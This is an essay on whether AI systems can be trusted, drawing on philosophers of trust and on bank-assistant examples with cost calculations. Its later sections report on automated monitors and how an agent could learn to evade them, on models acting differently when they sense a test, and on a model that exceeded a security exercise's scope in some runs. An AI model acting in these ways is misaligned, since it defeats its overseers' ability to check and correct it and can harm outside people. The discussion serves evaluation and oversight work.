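It follows that no AI system is *un*trustworthy either. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) reject the argument in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, and compare the supposed error of calling an AI system trustworthy or untrustworthy to assigning colours to numbers.

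The best-known version of this objection came from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the 52 experts appointed by the European Commission who published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. He wrote that the guiding idea was "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. In the same article, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces in part, he called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject.

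Metzinger asserted the point in a newspaper, and Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues for it by comparing three kinds of accounts of trust. Rational accounts treat trust as a calculation about what the trustee will do. Affective accounts, such as Baier's, add the trustee's goodwill, and normative accounts add what the trustee ought to do.

| Requirement | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account | Can AI meet it? |
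|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the trustee will act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belief that the trustee is competent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vulnerability of the trustor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Possibility of betrayal | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A particular motive | None | Goodwill | Commitment to the relationship | No |

AI meets every requirement of the rational account of trust, but Ryan argues that this account describes reliance instead, because it ignores why the trustee acts. In his view, the definitions of Gambetta and Coleman would also describe reliance. He does not conclude that people should distrust AI, since not trusting something is different from distrusting it. He worries that talk of trusting AI encourages people to treat machines as human and shifts responsibility away from the companies that build and use them.

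The premise about betrayal has exceptions. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting misuse, hoping that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. If the car comes back dented, they can hardly say they were betrayed. But this is a poor model for trust in a bank's software, so the exception gives little support to defenders of trustworthy AI.

The premise about what AI systems lack is more open to doubt than it was in 2020, when Ryan wrote about narrow AI, built for limited tasks. A language model does not acquire goodwill by being able to discuss anything, but it may appear to satisfy Jones's later view. If a customer tells the bank's assistant that she will repay her loan tomorrow based on its answer, the model may well answer more carefully, which looks like treating her reliance as a reason. An objector can reply that her sentence changes the output as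 any other text would, and that nothing matters to the model. The answers alone cannot show who is right. Jones herself left open the possibility that a machine could be trusted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes her 1996 statement that only agents, "natural or artificial", can be trusted. The argument is best understood as applying to present systems, with a third premise that evidence could overturn.

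People can feel betrayed by a machine without having been betrayed, so their feelings do not settle whether it can be trusted or only relied on. *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, by Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, discusses an American couple who sued Google after its navigation app led them into a dangerous neighbourhood, where attackers injured and robbed them. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis think reliance is the right attitude to such products, and attribute the urge to speak of trust to the products' design. A voice assistant converses, has a name and often a gendered voice, and performs so many functions that users find it hard to say what they are relying on it to do. These features explain why people might feel betrayed by a voice assistant.

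### Trusting the people behind the machine

One response is to accept the whole argument and read "I trust this assistant" as "I trust the people who made it and run it", much as someone who trusts a medicine may really trust its manufacturer and the regulator. Nguyen attributes a view of this kind to Sanford Goldberg, who holds that the betrayal people feel when a phone fails is really directed at the company. Ryan could readily accept this, since it returns responsibility to the people who make and run the system, as he wants.

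The slanted assistant, whose instructions lead it to leave out fees, fits this reading well. A customer who pays a hidden fee can complain about the bank without attributing any motive to the software. The misreading assistant is harder to fit. Even if the bank and both companies behind the model tested it diligently, it could still misread one table, and the customer could lose 400 euros without anyone having betrayed her. The people would have deserved her trust, but she would still have been wrong about the assistant's answer. Trust in the makers doesn't cover whether that particular answer was correct, which is what she most needed to know.

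Nguyen adds that makers often do not understand or control what a machine-learning system does, so a user who trusts their intentions still knows little about how it will behave. Even with a product as simple as a rope, trusting the maker is different from judging the product. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope cares about what has happened to it since it left the factory, not about the manufacturer's goodwill. Similarly, what happens to a foundation model after it leaves its developer matters when a deployer adds its own instructions and documents.

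Hawley doubted that groups such as companies can be trusted at all, because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to them. If she was right, "I trust the bank" needs as much reinterpretation as "I trust the assistant", and the customer is trusting individual employees whom she will never meet. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, thinks that Hawley shifted the burden of proof but defends trust in groups by appealing to their commitments. This seems right for a bank, which can make a promise, break it and owe compensation. Jones, too, counted firms and governments among the things that have wills.

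### Trust as the end of questioning

Nguyen rejects the premise that only something with motives or commitments can betray anyone. He describes a form of trust, the *unquestioning attitude*, which means relying on something while putting its reliability out of mind. A walker on a pavement doesn't think about whether it will hold. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, the same walker tests each step and may still put her full weight on the ground, so she relies on it without trusting it. Nguyen also quotes a trail-running manual that tells runners not to trust wooden bridges and stiles, which means slowing down and paying attention, not avoiding them.

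The attitude is a disposition, so one moment of doubt does not end it, and it comes in degrees. Nguyen argues that people need it because their capacities are limited, and nobody could get through a day while questioning everything they depend on. It also explains how people can feel betrayed by an object. When people stop questioning a rope, a calendar or a search engine, they make it part of their own thinking and acting, so its failure feels like the failure of their own memory or hands. Nguyen points to people who lived through earthquakes and said afterwards that they no longer trusted the ground.

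One objection is that this is a figure of speech, since the ground has not wronged anyone. Nguyen agrees that objects are not open to moral criticism. He proposes two kinds of trust that share a family resemblance, one for agents and one for anything that a person can stop questioning. Tallant's *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't* also argues that people really do trust inanimate objects, and that the standard theories have trouble explaining this.

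Nguyen's account convincingly describes what people do. Many users plainly stop questioning a chatbot, and "mere reliance" is a weak description of someone who copies its answers into a contract. The account is much less helpful for certifying an AI system as trustworthy, because the fact that people can stop questioning a system does not show that they should. Whether the bank's assistant deserves unquestioning trust still depends on how often it is right and how much harm a mistake would do.

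*Caveat Usor* applies the unquestioning attitude to AI and adds a safeguard, *epistemic vigilance*, which is a readiness to start questioning again when signs of malfunction appear. Actively searching for such signs would be incompatible with trust. The safeguard works well for things that show signs of failing beforehand, such as ground that cracks before it gives way. A language model often gives no such warning. If the assistant states a fee of 0% when the correct fee is 1%, its sentence is just as fluent and the figure looks just as plausible. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis note that voice assistants typically state things without indicating how uncertain they are. Vigilance protects the customer against nonsense and contradictions, but a plausible wrong figure is more likely to cost her 400 euros.

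### Functions in place of motives

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp proposed in 2023 to ground trustworthiness in what a thing is supposed to do. As Kara summarises their view, an AI system is trustworthy if it reliably fulfils its intended function within ethically acceptable boundaries. On this view, the trustee needs no motives and need not have made a commitment. A heart ought to pump blood, in the sense that it is defective if it doesn't, even though it has made no commitment to do so. In the same sense, an assistant whose function is to state fees ought to state them correctly, and a customer can hold it to that standard without assuming that it cares.

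If fulfilling a function makes something trustworthy, then a good shelf is trustworthy, since shelves have functions too. This removes the distinction between trust and reliance that Baier and Hawley wanted. A defender might accept this and say that people and shelves are both trustworthy and differ only in where their obligations come from. That position is consistent, but it abandons the reaction of betrayal as the test of trust, so an objector who began from that test has no reason to accept it.

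A system's function also depends on who assigns it. The lender's assistant that steers customers towards expensive loans does exactly what its designers intended, so it can be faulted only for crossing the "ethically acceptable boundaries", which need a separate justification. The function of a foundation model is even harder to settle, because its developer intends it for thousands of uses and the lender for one. The account gives the clearest results for the finished product, where the deployer has said what the assistant is for.

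### A separate concept for AI

Zanotti and colleagues begin by asking what purpose "trustworthy AI" serves as a concept. They think both kinds of existing theory have a drawback. Accounts that require motives keep trust distinct from reliance but cannot apply to AI. Accounts that require only good evidence of performance apply to AI easily, but under them calling a system trustworthy means little more than calling it reliable.

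Zanotti and colleagues base their answer on the European guidelines, which list seven requirements. One of these, technical robustness and safety, covers accuracy and resistance to attack. The others include human oversight, privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability. Their example is an algorithm that detects skin cancer. It may match or beat doctors in testing and still do worse on dark skin, because its training images under-represented some patients. It may also be so opaque that nobody can say who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis. They use "trustworthy" for systems that are reliable and also satisfactory in these respects, because the word is already in use.

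So they separate trust in people from trust in AI. In both cases, a vulnerable trustor needs the trustee to be reliable and needs some further reassurance. When a colleague, Jessie, holds a rickety ladder, her moral obligation not to let the climber fall on purpose provides that reassurance. With an AI system, it comes from the fairness, transparency and human oversight built into the system's design and use. Motives are therefore necessary for trust between people but irrelevant to trust in AI, and the argument about betrayal applies only to trust between people.

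This could justify a new kind of trust for every appliance, but Zanotti and colleagues argue that AI differs from lifts and thermostats. It takes part in decisions that greatly affect people's lives, it acts with considerable autonomy, and nobody has explicitly told it how to get from input to output. Its behaviour is therefore uncertain in something like the way a person's is.

An objector could accept all of this and still ask why the extra ingredient should be called trust, when we could just say "reliable and fair". Zanotti and colleagues reply that reliance can hardly capture risk and vulnerability, but this is their weakest point. A parachutist risks her life when she relies on a parachute. Baier's shoppers are highly vulnerable, and Baier's point is that they rely on the shop without trusting it. Unpredictability does not require a new concept either, since the muddy field is unpredictable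 too.

They also fear that if engineers add ethics to the definition of reliability, moral questions will become design problems and people will escape responsibility for them. A checklist for trustworthiness could have the same effect. Organisations provide accountability and human oversight, and a label on the system can hide which organisation has failed to provide them.

Their complaint against replacing "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", as Ryan proposes, still holds, because "reliable" leaves open what the system is reliable at and for whom. An average accuracy of 95% can hide 98% for one group of patients and 80% for another. Someone who prefers the vocabulary of reliance can meet the complaint by specifying what the system must do and for whom, as in the contracts of Jacovi and colleagues. The two words are equally uninformative without such a specification, and the choice between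 them makes little practical difference once it is written.

### Relying without watching

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), Andrea Ferrario and Michele Loi use a test of trust that does not mention betrayal or goodwill. They start from the idea that to trust something is to rely on it with little or no monitoring. Monitoring is anything the trustor does, after deciding to rely on the trustee, to find out whether the trustee has done the job. For example, a doctor who uses an AI diagnosis can monitor it by discussing it with colleagues or looking for errors in the data behind it.

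Little monitoring is not enough for good trust, because people also skip checks out of laziness or haste. In earlier work with Eleonora Viganò, Ferrario and Loi distinguished *simple* trust, a disposition to rely without monitoring and without any belief about trustworthiness, from *reflective* trust, which consists of the belief alone. *Paradigmatic* trust combines the belief with the lack of monitoring. In the best case, the user has good grounds for the belief, the system's real trustworthiness causes it, and the belief in turn causes the user to monitor less. Ferrario and Loi take the requirement about causes from Jacovi and colleagues. Their table of four doctors, slightly simplified, shows how belief and monitoring can vary separately:

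| | Little monitoring | Much monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-founded belief that the AI is trustworthy** | A trained doctor has used the AI many times, knows its error patterns and has discussed it with its engineers | A careful doctor thinks the AI does what it promises but still looks for obvious errors |
| **No such belief** | An enthusiast relies on colleagues' praise or a pleasant interface | A doctor who started a few days ago has never used the AI |

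Only the trained doctor has justified paradigmatic trust, and only if she doesn't check the system because she believes it is trustworthy. A doctor does not trust the system in this sense if she has read about its excellent test results and would like to check its answers, but her hospital gives her no chance to. The careful doctor is a harder case, because Ferrario and Loi say that this doctor believes the AI to be trustworthy only under supervision, which sounds more like a belief about the AI and the doctor together.

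If trust is defined as a lack of monitoring, an observer can measure it, for instance by recording the share of answers that a doctor verifies. But the definition also implies that people trust their shelves, since they rarely inspect them, and Simion and Kelp's account has the same consequence. Zanotti and colleagues ask whether a lack of monitoring is enough to distinguish trust from reliance, and conclude that the discussion soon becomes a clash of intuitions. The definition is still useful to someone who has to decide how much to check, because it describes that decision.

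### Explanations, doctors and patients

Researchers often say that explaining an AI system builds trust in it. Ferrario and Loi accept this only if the explanation gives the user good reason to believe the system is trustworthy and that belief leads the user to monitor it less. They argue that explanations usually meet neither condition.

An explanation does not measure reliability. A model that comes with explanations but has passed only a small test needs at least as much supervision as an opaque one that has succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases. Explanations can help engineers find faults before release, but the improved model's record then justifies the doctor's trust, and the doctor need not know how the engineers improved it. When a doctor using the model studies the explanation of a diagnosis, she is monitoring that diagnosis. She may be right to do so, but by this definition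 she is not trusting the system more.

The bank's notice that its assistant is much better on recent loans than on older ones lets customers with recent loans stop checking. Ferrario and Loi could argue that this isn't a counterexample to their claim, because the notice gives measured accuracy and no explanation of how the assistant works. Their claim is strongest for explanations of single answers, which the user has to read one at a time.

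When the trustor is a member of the public, such as a patient, the trustee is usually a doctor who uses an AI system rather than the system by itself. Ferrario and Loi call this pair the *AI-user dyad*. They describe an experienced dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about whether a patient's skin lesion is cancer. He wants to overrule it but hesitates, because on average it is more accurate than doctors with his experience. A tool then highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the AI, and they lie far from the lesion, so he follows his own judgement. The explanation does not make the AI more accurate, and the dermatologist monitors it more closely, but the patient receives a better diagnosis.

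This leads to their apparent paradox that the public can trust AI only if it trusts the users of AI not to trust it completely. The paradox disappears when we specify who trusts whom. The patient does less checking herself because the doctor still checks as much as before.

A version of the bank example illustrates the dependence with figures. Suppose a clerk reviews the assistant's answers before customers see them, catches four of the five errors in every 100 answers and never overrules a correct one, so that 99% of the answers customers receive are right. A customer then gains 15.80 euros on average if she acts without checking and 14.80 if she checks, so it is sensible for her to stop checking. If the clerk comes to trust the assistant and stops reviewing, accuracy falls back to 95%. The customer may have no way of noticing this, and if she still acts without checking, she loses an average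 of one euro per question.

Her trust also requires the clerk not to overrule correct answers. If he catches the same four errors but also replaces three correct answers with wrong ones, the pair is right only 96% of the time, and the customer should go back to checking. Explanations could make his judgement better or worse, since a plausible one may lead him to drop a justified doubt. Ferrario and Loi mention Ramón Alvarado's scepticism about whether doctors can detect an AI's errors. They present their own argument as a priori and call for experiments to test it. The mixed results that Raees and Papangelis collected are a reason not to assume what those experiments would show. Ferrario and Loi still think explanations are a meaningful substitute for evidence that patients lack. Patients lack it because nobody has tested each doctor with each system on many cases, and hospitals would be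 unlikely to publish the results.

### What checking is worth

If trust means unmonitored reliance, a customer without a clerk should not trust an assistant that is right 95% of the time. As before, acting on its answers unchecked loses 1 euro per question on average (0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 400), while checking every answer first gains 14 euros (0.95 × 20 − 5).

Each check costs 5 euros and prevents an average loss of 20, for a net gain of 15. The customer should rely on the assistant, because she gains 14 euros by doing so and nothing by ignoring it, but she should not trust it in this sense. Coleman's condition gives the same answer about unchecked reliance but does not cover the better option.

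Compared with checked reliance, trust can never save her more than the 5 euros that a check costs. A perfect assistant would be worth 20 euros per question if she didn't check it and 15 if she did. Trust matters more where checking is expensive, as for a patient who would need a second specialist, or impossible, as for a customer who has lost her loan agreement. That customer should ignore this assistant. If she uses it anyway, she doesn't monitor it because she can't, so Ferrario and Loi would not call her attitude paradigmatic trust.

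These results assume a check that catches every error. If it catches only a share *c* of them, checked reliance is worth

0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × (1 − *c*) × 400 − 5 = 20*c* − 6 euros

A customer who catches 80% of errors gains 10 euros per question. One who catches fewer than 30% would do better not to use the assistant, though she may feel safe because she always checks. Checking only some answers is not a good compromise if the questions are all alike, because checking half of them perfectly gives 6.50 euros, midway between the two results above. Spot checks make sense when she can aim them at the riskier questions, or when she is still finding out how accurate the assistant is.

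### When a program does the watching

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, too many for a person to follow, so companies also use automated monitors, programs that examine an agent's work or internal activity and flag suspicious cases. On Ferrario and Loi's account, a person who relies on an agent because a monitor checks it does not trust the agent by itself, but she does trust the monitor if she never examines it. Baier made the corresponding point about forced labour, that people who rely on coercion to get work done still have to trust the overseer with the whip to do his part.

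An example shows why trust moves in this direction. Suppose the bank's assistant now arranges repayments itself, the stakes are unchanged, and a monitor checks each case for 10 cents, while the customer's own check costs 5 euros. If the monitor catches 90% of errors, the arrangement is worth 16.90 euros per case, compared with 14 euros when she checks perfectly herself. The monitor remains the better choice as long as it catches more than about 75% of errors. At 50%, the arrangement is worth only 8.90 euros.

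The customer cannot see that percentage, and she cannot tell from a lack of alerts whether the agent is doing well or the monitor is missing the agent's mistakes. Unless someone has measured how many of those mistakes the monitor catches, her trust in it is no better grounded than the enthusiastic doctor's trust in a pleasant interface.

Someone has to check the monitor, at least from time to time. The bank could plant known errors among the repayments and count how many the monitor flags. The count would be a good guide to how well the monitor catches ordinary misreadings that resemble the planted ones, but a much poorer guide to how well it would catch an agent that had learned what the monitor looks for.

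## Competence and alignment, in the assistant and in its developer

A customer who relies on a monitored agent also depends on the people who built and tested the monitor. She needs them to be competent and to work in her interest. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) apply both expectations to an AI assistant and its developer, and ask when users have good reason to hold them. They wrote the paper at Google DeepMind and Google Research, so their employer was one of the developers in question.

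Manzini and colleagues write about an assistant that plans and carries out tasks for its user, such as organising a birthday party and paying for the venue from the user's account. Highly capable assistants of this kind did not exist in 2024, and the researchers called their approach speculative. The bank's assistant has some of this independence once it arranges repayments itself.

### Four conditions

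The framework has two facets and two loci. Competence means having the skills or capabilities to do what one is supposed to do. Alignment means fitting the user's values and interests. The loci are the assistant and its developer, which may be a company, a group of researchers or a state. This gives four conditions:

- The assistant has the capabilities to do what it is supposed to do.
- The assistant is aligned with users' values and interests.
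- The developer has the competence to build an assistant with those capabilities.
- The developer has the competence, motives and commitments to build an assistant that is aligned.

The conditions on the assistant define trustworthiness, and Manzini and colleagues think a developer must meet the conditions on the developer to produce a trustworthy assistant. They imagine a medical assistant fine-tuned on a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss their health. Its advice would sound convincing but be unsafe, although nobody wanted to harm the patients. A developer's good motives are therefore not enough to align an assistant, because training a model to serve its users also takes technical skill.

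An assistant's trustworthiness depends less on its developer's than the conditions suggest. A developer that cared only about profit could still produce an honest assistant as long as honesty was profitable, and Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that companies have this incentive. Users would notice no difference until someone offered the company more money for biased recommendations than it earned from honest ones. The developer's motives therefore matter less for the assistant's current answers than for how the next version will behave. A developer's good qualities also do not guarantee a good assistant, because large models can behave in ways that even careful developers do not expect.

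### The bank's assistant in the grid

For the bank's assistant, the conditions might look like this:

| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant** | It finds the customer's loan agreement and reads the fee correctly | It recommends what suits the customer, whichever product pays the bank |
| **Developer** | The people who built it can make it accurate and can tell when it stops being accurate | They want it to serve customers and know how to train it to do so |

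Manzini and colleagues give the example of a user who sees her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her tastes, when its design favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access to her. A bank could do the same with insurance. Suppose the customer asks which policy to buy with her loan, and two policies offer identical cover. One costs 240 euros a year and earns the bank nothing, while the other costs 300 euros and earns it a commission of 50 euros. The assistant describes both policies accurately but recommends the second.

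This assistant would get a perfect score on a test of 1,000 factual questions about insurance, yet the customer loses 60 euros a year. To find the problem, an auditor could write 200 pairs of cases that differ only in which policy pays the commission. If the recommendation switches towards the policy that pays the commission in 60 pairs and away from it in 5, the commission is influencing the advice. This paired test works only if the assistant has information about commissions. An assistant that had learned to favour a policy by its name would pass, so the auditor would also have to swap the names.

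The same bias can have different causes in the developer's half of the grid. The bank may have told the assistant to prefer policies that pay commission, which is a failure of motive. Or company B may have fine-tuned the model on old conversations with the bank's sales staff, who earned commission, without realizing what the model would learn, which is a failure of competence.

### Justified trust

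Manzini and colleagues call trust justified when it is well-founded given the trustor's evidence. Suppose the customer reads a careful audit that found no bias in the assistant, and the bank signs its first commission deal the following week. Her trust is still justified, but the assistant no longer deserves it. Another customer might trust an excellent assistant because it has a friendly name. The assistant would deserve his trust, but the trust would not be justified.

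Manzini and colleagues say that what ultimately matters is whether the trustee is trustworthy, but that people have to act on the evidence they have. They call trust based on that evidence "justified", but at one point they also use the word for trust in an assistant that actually meets the conditions. The evidence-based sense is more useful to a customer, who has no other way of finding out whether the conditions hold.

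Justification in this sense permits trust but does not require it, so a customer with excellent evidence does nothing wrong by continuing to check. Justified trust also differs from what Jacovi and colleagues call warranted trust, which depends on what causes the trust. A customer who relies on a skilfully forged audit may have justified trust, but that trust is not warranted, because the forgery would look the same however the assistant behaved.

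The forged audit also points to a problem with judging trust by the trustor's evidence, since developers control much of that evidence. Manzini and colleagues note that users find it hard to learn what an assistant optimises for and which safety checks its developer has carried out. A bank that published only its favourable test results could make its customers' trust easier to justify without improving the assistant. A customer who suspected this would have to count the missing results as evidence too.

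### Confidence in rules and institutions

People often rely on someone whose motives they know nothing about. A patient may never have met her doctor, but she expects good care because of professional norms, certification and the law. Manzini and colleagues, following other philosophers, call this confidence and distinguish it from trust. Trust tends to require beliefs about the trustee's motives, values or commitments, whereas confidence requires beliefs about the external rules and mechanisms that govern the trustee's behaviour.

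The bank's customer could therefore have confidence without trust. She may think the bank is willing to overcharge her and still expect the right fee, because a regulator fines banks that misstate fees and an ombudsman can order a refund. If the regulator stopped enforcing the rules, she would lose her confidence, but someone who trusted the bank's motives would still have a reason to rely on it.

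When parties may legitimately have competing interests, Manzini and colleagues think that assurances and guarantees are a better basis than trust. This applies to a bank and a borrower, and also to a company and the users of its assistant. The framework thus implies that users should mostly seek confidence in the developer's alignment rather than try to trust it. Confidence requires working institutions, but Manzini and colleagues observe that AI lacks the well-defined standards and norms of older industries.

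### Three levels of evidence

Manzini and colleagues want developers and others to supply evidence at three levels, and think that none is sufficient alone.

Evidence about the assistant's *design* comes from alignment research, tests throughout development and monitoring after release. Manzini and colleagues complain that most evaluations examine the model and neglect its users. The bank should also study, for instance, whether a warm tone leads customers to believe the assistant is on their side when it discusses insurance.

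Design tests leave gaps because developers cannot foresee every use, and because assistants will have to deal with other people's assistants, for example when two users want the last concert tickets. The developer also holds a great deal of personal information about its users. Manzini and colleagues therefore ask for evidence about *organisational practice*, such as published principles, internal review bodies and testing teams independent of the people who build the product. They favour claims precise enough to be shown false. "Nobody who writes the assistant's instructions earns commission" is such a claim, unlike "we put customers first".

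A company can still break its principles. Manzini and colleagues point out that making commitments may improve a company's reputation at once, while failing to meet them often has few consequences. *Third-party governance* is meant to correct this through auditors, regulators, standards bodies and ways for users to seek redress. One of their examples of betrayed customers is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software recognised official tests and reduced emissions only during them. Because the cars passed, no one could have detected the deception from the test results alone.

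### When evidence replaces trust

Manzini and colleagues accept that the more evidence people have, the less they need to trust, and that documentation can, in certain cases, "largely replace the need for direct trust in developers". Their programme for supporting justified trust would therefore make some trust unnecessary. This is a problem only for someone who thinks trust is valuable in itself. The bank's customer wants the right fee and a suitable policy, and is no worse off if she needs less trust to get them.

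Evidence can replace some of the customer's trust. If she has seen the assistant answer 38 of 40 questions correctly, its real accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 99%. If a consumer organisation tests it on 4,000 similar questions and finds 3,800 correct answers, the plausible range shrinks to 94.3% to 95.7%. Her best estimate is 95% in both cases. After the larger test, she no longer has to trust that the assistant isn't much worse than it seems, but she still has to trust that the bank hasn't changed it since the test.

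She also has to trust the consumer organisation, because she did not see the 4,000 answers. Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, an evaluator of AI models' abilities and risks, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that outside evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but they could judge for themselves whether the evidence supported the conclusions.

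Evaluators often cannot do this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could help other developers. This is a legitimate reason for secrecy of the kind Manzini and colleagues allow, but it means readers must rely on METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

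### Whose alignment, and which developer

Manzini and colleagues use "alignment" to mean both the benevolence and the integrity of the 1995 model, which can require opposite things. Suppose the customer asks the assistant to overstate her income on a loan application. Helping would serve what she wants, but honesty requires the assistant to refuse. Her own values and interests may also conflict, for instance if she wants a loan that she cannot afford. Manzini and colleagues leave open whose values and interests an assistant should follow, because following a user's may harm the user or other people. Until someone answers that question, two auditors could disagree about whether the same refusal was a failure of alignment.

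AI safety researchers also commonly use "alignment" to mean whether a system does what its developer intends. An assistant that recommends the 300-euro policy on the bank's instructions is aligned with the bank but not with the customer. A developer's statement that its model is well aligned may therefore be true but of no use to her.

The word "developer" is also too broad. Manzini and colleagues concede that dividing trust between assistants and developers is "reductionist", since one company may make a model that another turns into a product. In the bank example, company A might be competent and well-meaning while the bank's motives are at fault, but the grid has only one row for both. Manzini and colleagues add that this division of work makes it hard to assign responsibility, because the maker of a foundation model cannot anticipate every application and the company that deploys it may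 have no access to the underlying model.

### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows why competence and alignment need separate evidence. It considers whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting on aims that nobody gave them. It divides this into several questions, including whether the models have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm unnoticed), whether they have severe misalignment that Anthropic has not found, and whether safeguards would limit the damage. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report covers the period up to 15 July and rates the risk as low, whereas Anthropic had called it very low in February.

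In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the models.

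The verdict puts a probable limit on the models' competence as of July. The bank's customer cannot learn from it whether a Claude model would read her fee table correctly, because a model that is unable to cause a catastrophe may be excellent or poor at that task. Limited ability also counts in the models' favour here, whereas a customer would count it against an assistant. Such limits are also hard to establish. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the main models in the August report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model sometimes misinterpreted subtle instructions, but it solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and the tasks were not hard enough to show where its abilities ended.

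The verdict is very weak evidence that the models are aligned. If a model is too weak to do great harm, the absence of great harm does not show what it would do if it were stronger. Evidence about smaller harms is less reassuring. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models were off. The result is therefore evidence about the model itself, but it doesn't show how often customers would encounter this behaviour in a finished product.

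In March, METR (2026) warned that Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines the figures for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, internal signs indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped one of its choices. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

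The evidence about Anthropic's own competence is mixed. Anthropic reached a conclusion that outside reviewers share, but Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could therefore have justifiably trusted the monitoring, then lost that trust on reading the rest. The Next Web reports a more concrete lapse, in which filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on a large set of contractors' conversations for eleven months. The public learned of this from Anthropic's own report, which is some evidence of the company's openness but does not make the lapse less serious.

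Jurkovic and colleagues did not judge Anthropic's motives, but their review provides a little evidence about them, because Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it and it was published without redactions. Other evidence is mixed. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading AI company to spend too little on safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares a critic's list of Anthropic's decisions with one from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The critic objects, for example, that Anthropic dropped a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei cites commercially costly decisions, such as strict safeguards against biological misuse. Costly decisions are better evidence of motive than statements of principle, though Mowshowitz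 thinks other considerations forced some of them. Neither list shows whether the assistant would give a borrower honest advice about insurance.

Some critics doubt that METR can provide third-party evidence at all. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, because METR has too few staff, its employees have social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. This is a strong objection to treating METR as a regulator but a weaker reason to ignore METR's findings, since an evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would hardly have called its report far from adequate. The bank's customer could learn something from such a review, but it would give her little of the confidence that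 an enforceable rule provides.

The verdict also becomes less useful as models improve, and this can happen quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of attempting something catastrophic, a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to do it, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. The risk is the product of the three, or 1 in 20,000. If the chance that the model is able to do it rises to 50%, the risk becomes 1 in 40, even though its alignment and the safeguards have not changed. To bring the risk back down, the developer would have to cut the other two probabilities by a combined factor of 500. A more capable model would probably also be better at getting round the safeguards, so even that might not be enough.

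Capabilities had already increased by the time Jurkovic and colleagues published their review on 20 October. In observations dated 23 September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, at tasks whose results are easy to verify. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, which makes it harder to know when a model's limited ability no longer protects against harm. On the separate danger that AI will speed up its own development, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though the catastrophic risk was still low. A bank that adopted a newer model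 in November could not rely on the July verdict and would need evidence about that model's alignment and safeguards.

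## Trusting an AI system as a source of knowledge

*Epistemic trust* means taking something as true because a source says so, when one cannot check it oneself. Most people who read METR's verdict on Anthropic's models cannot inspect the evidence for it, and few could judge that evidence if they saw it. Those who believe the verdict believe it because METR gave it. People put the same trust in a chatbot whenever they ask it a question and believe the answer.

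### Why nobody can check everything

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence for them. For example, he believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because there is too much of it and much of it takes years of training to understand.

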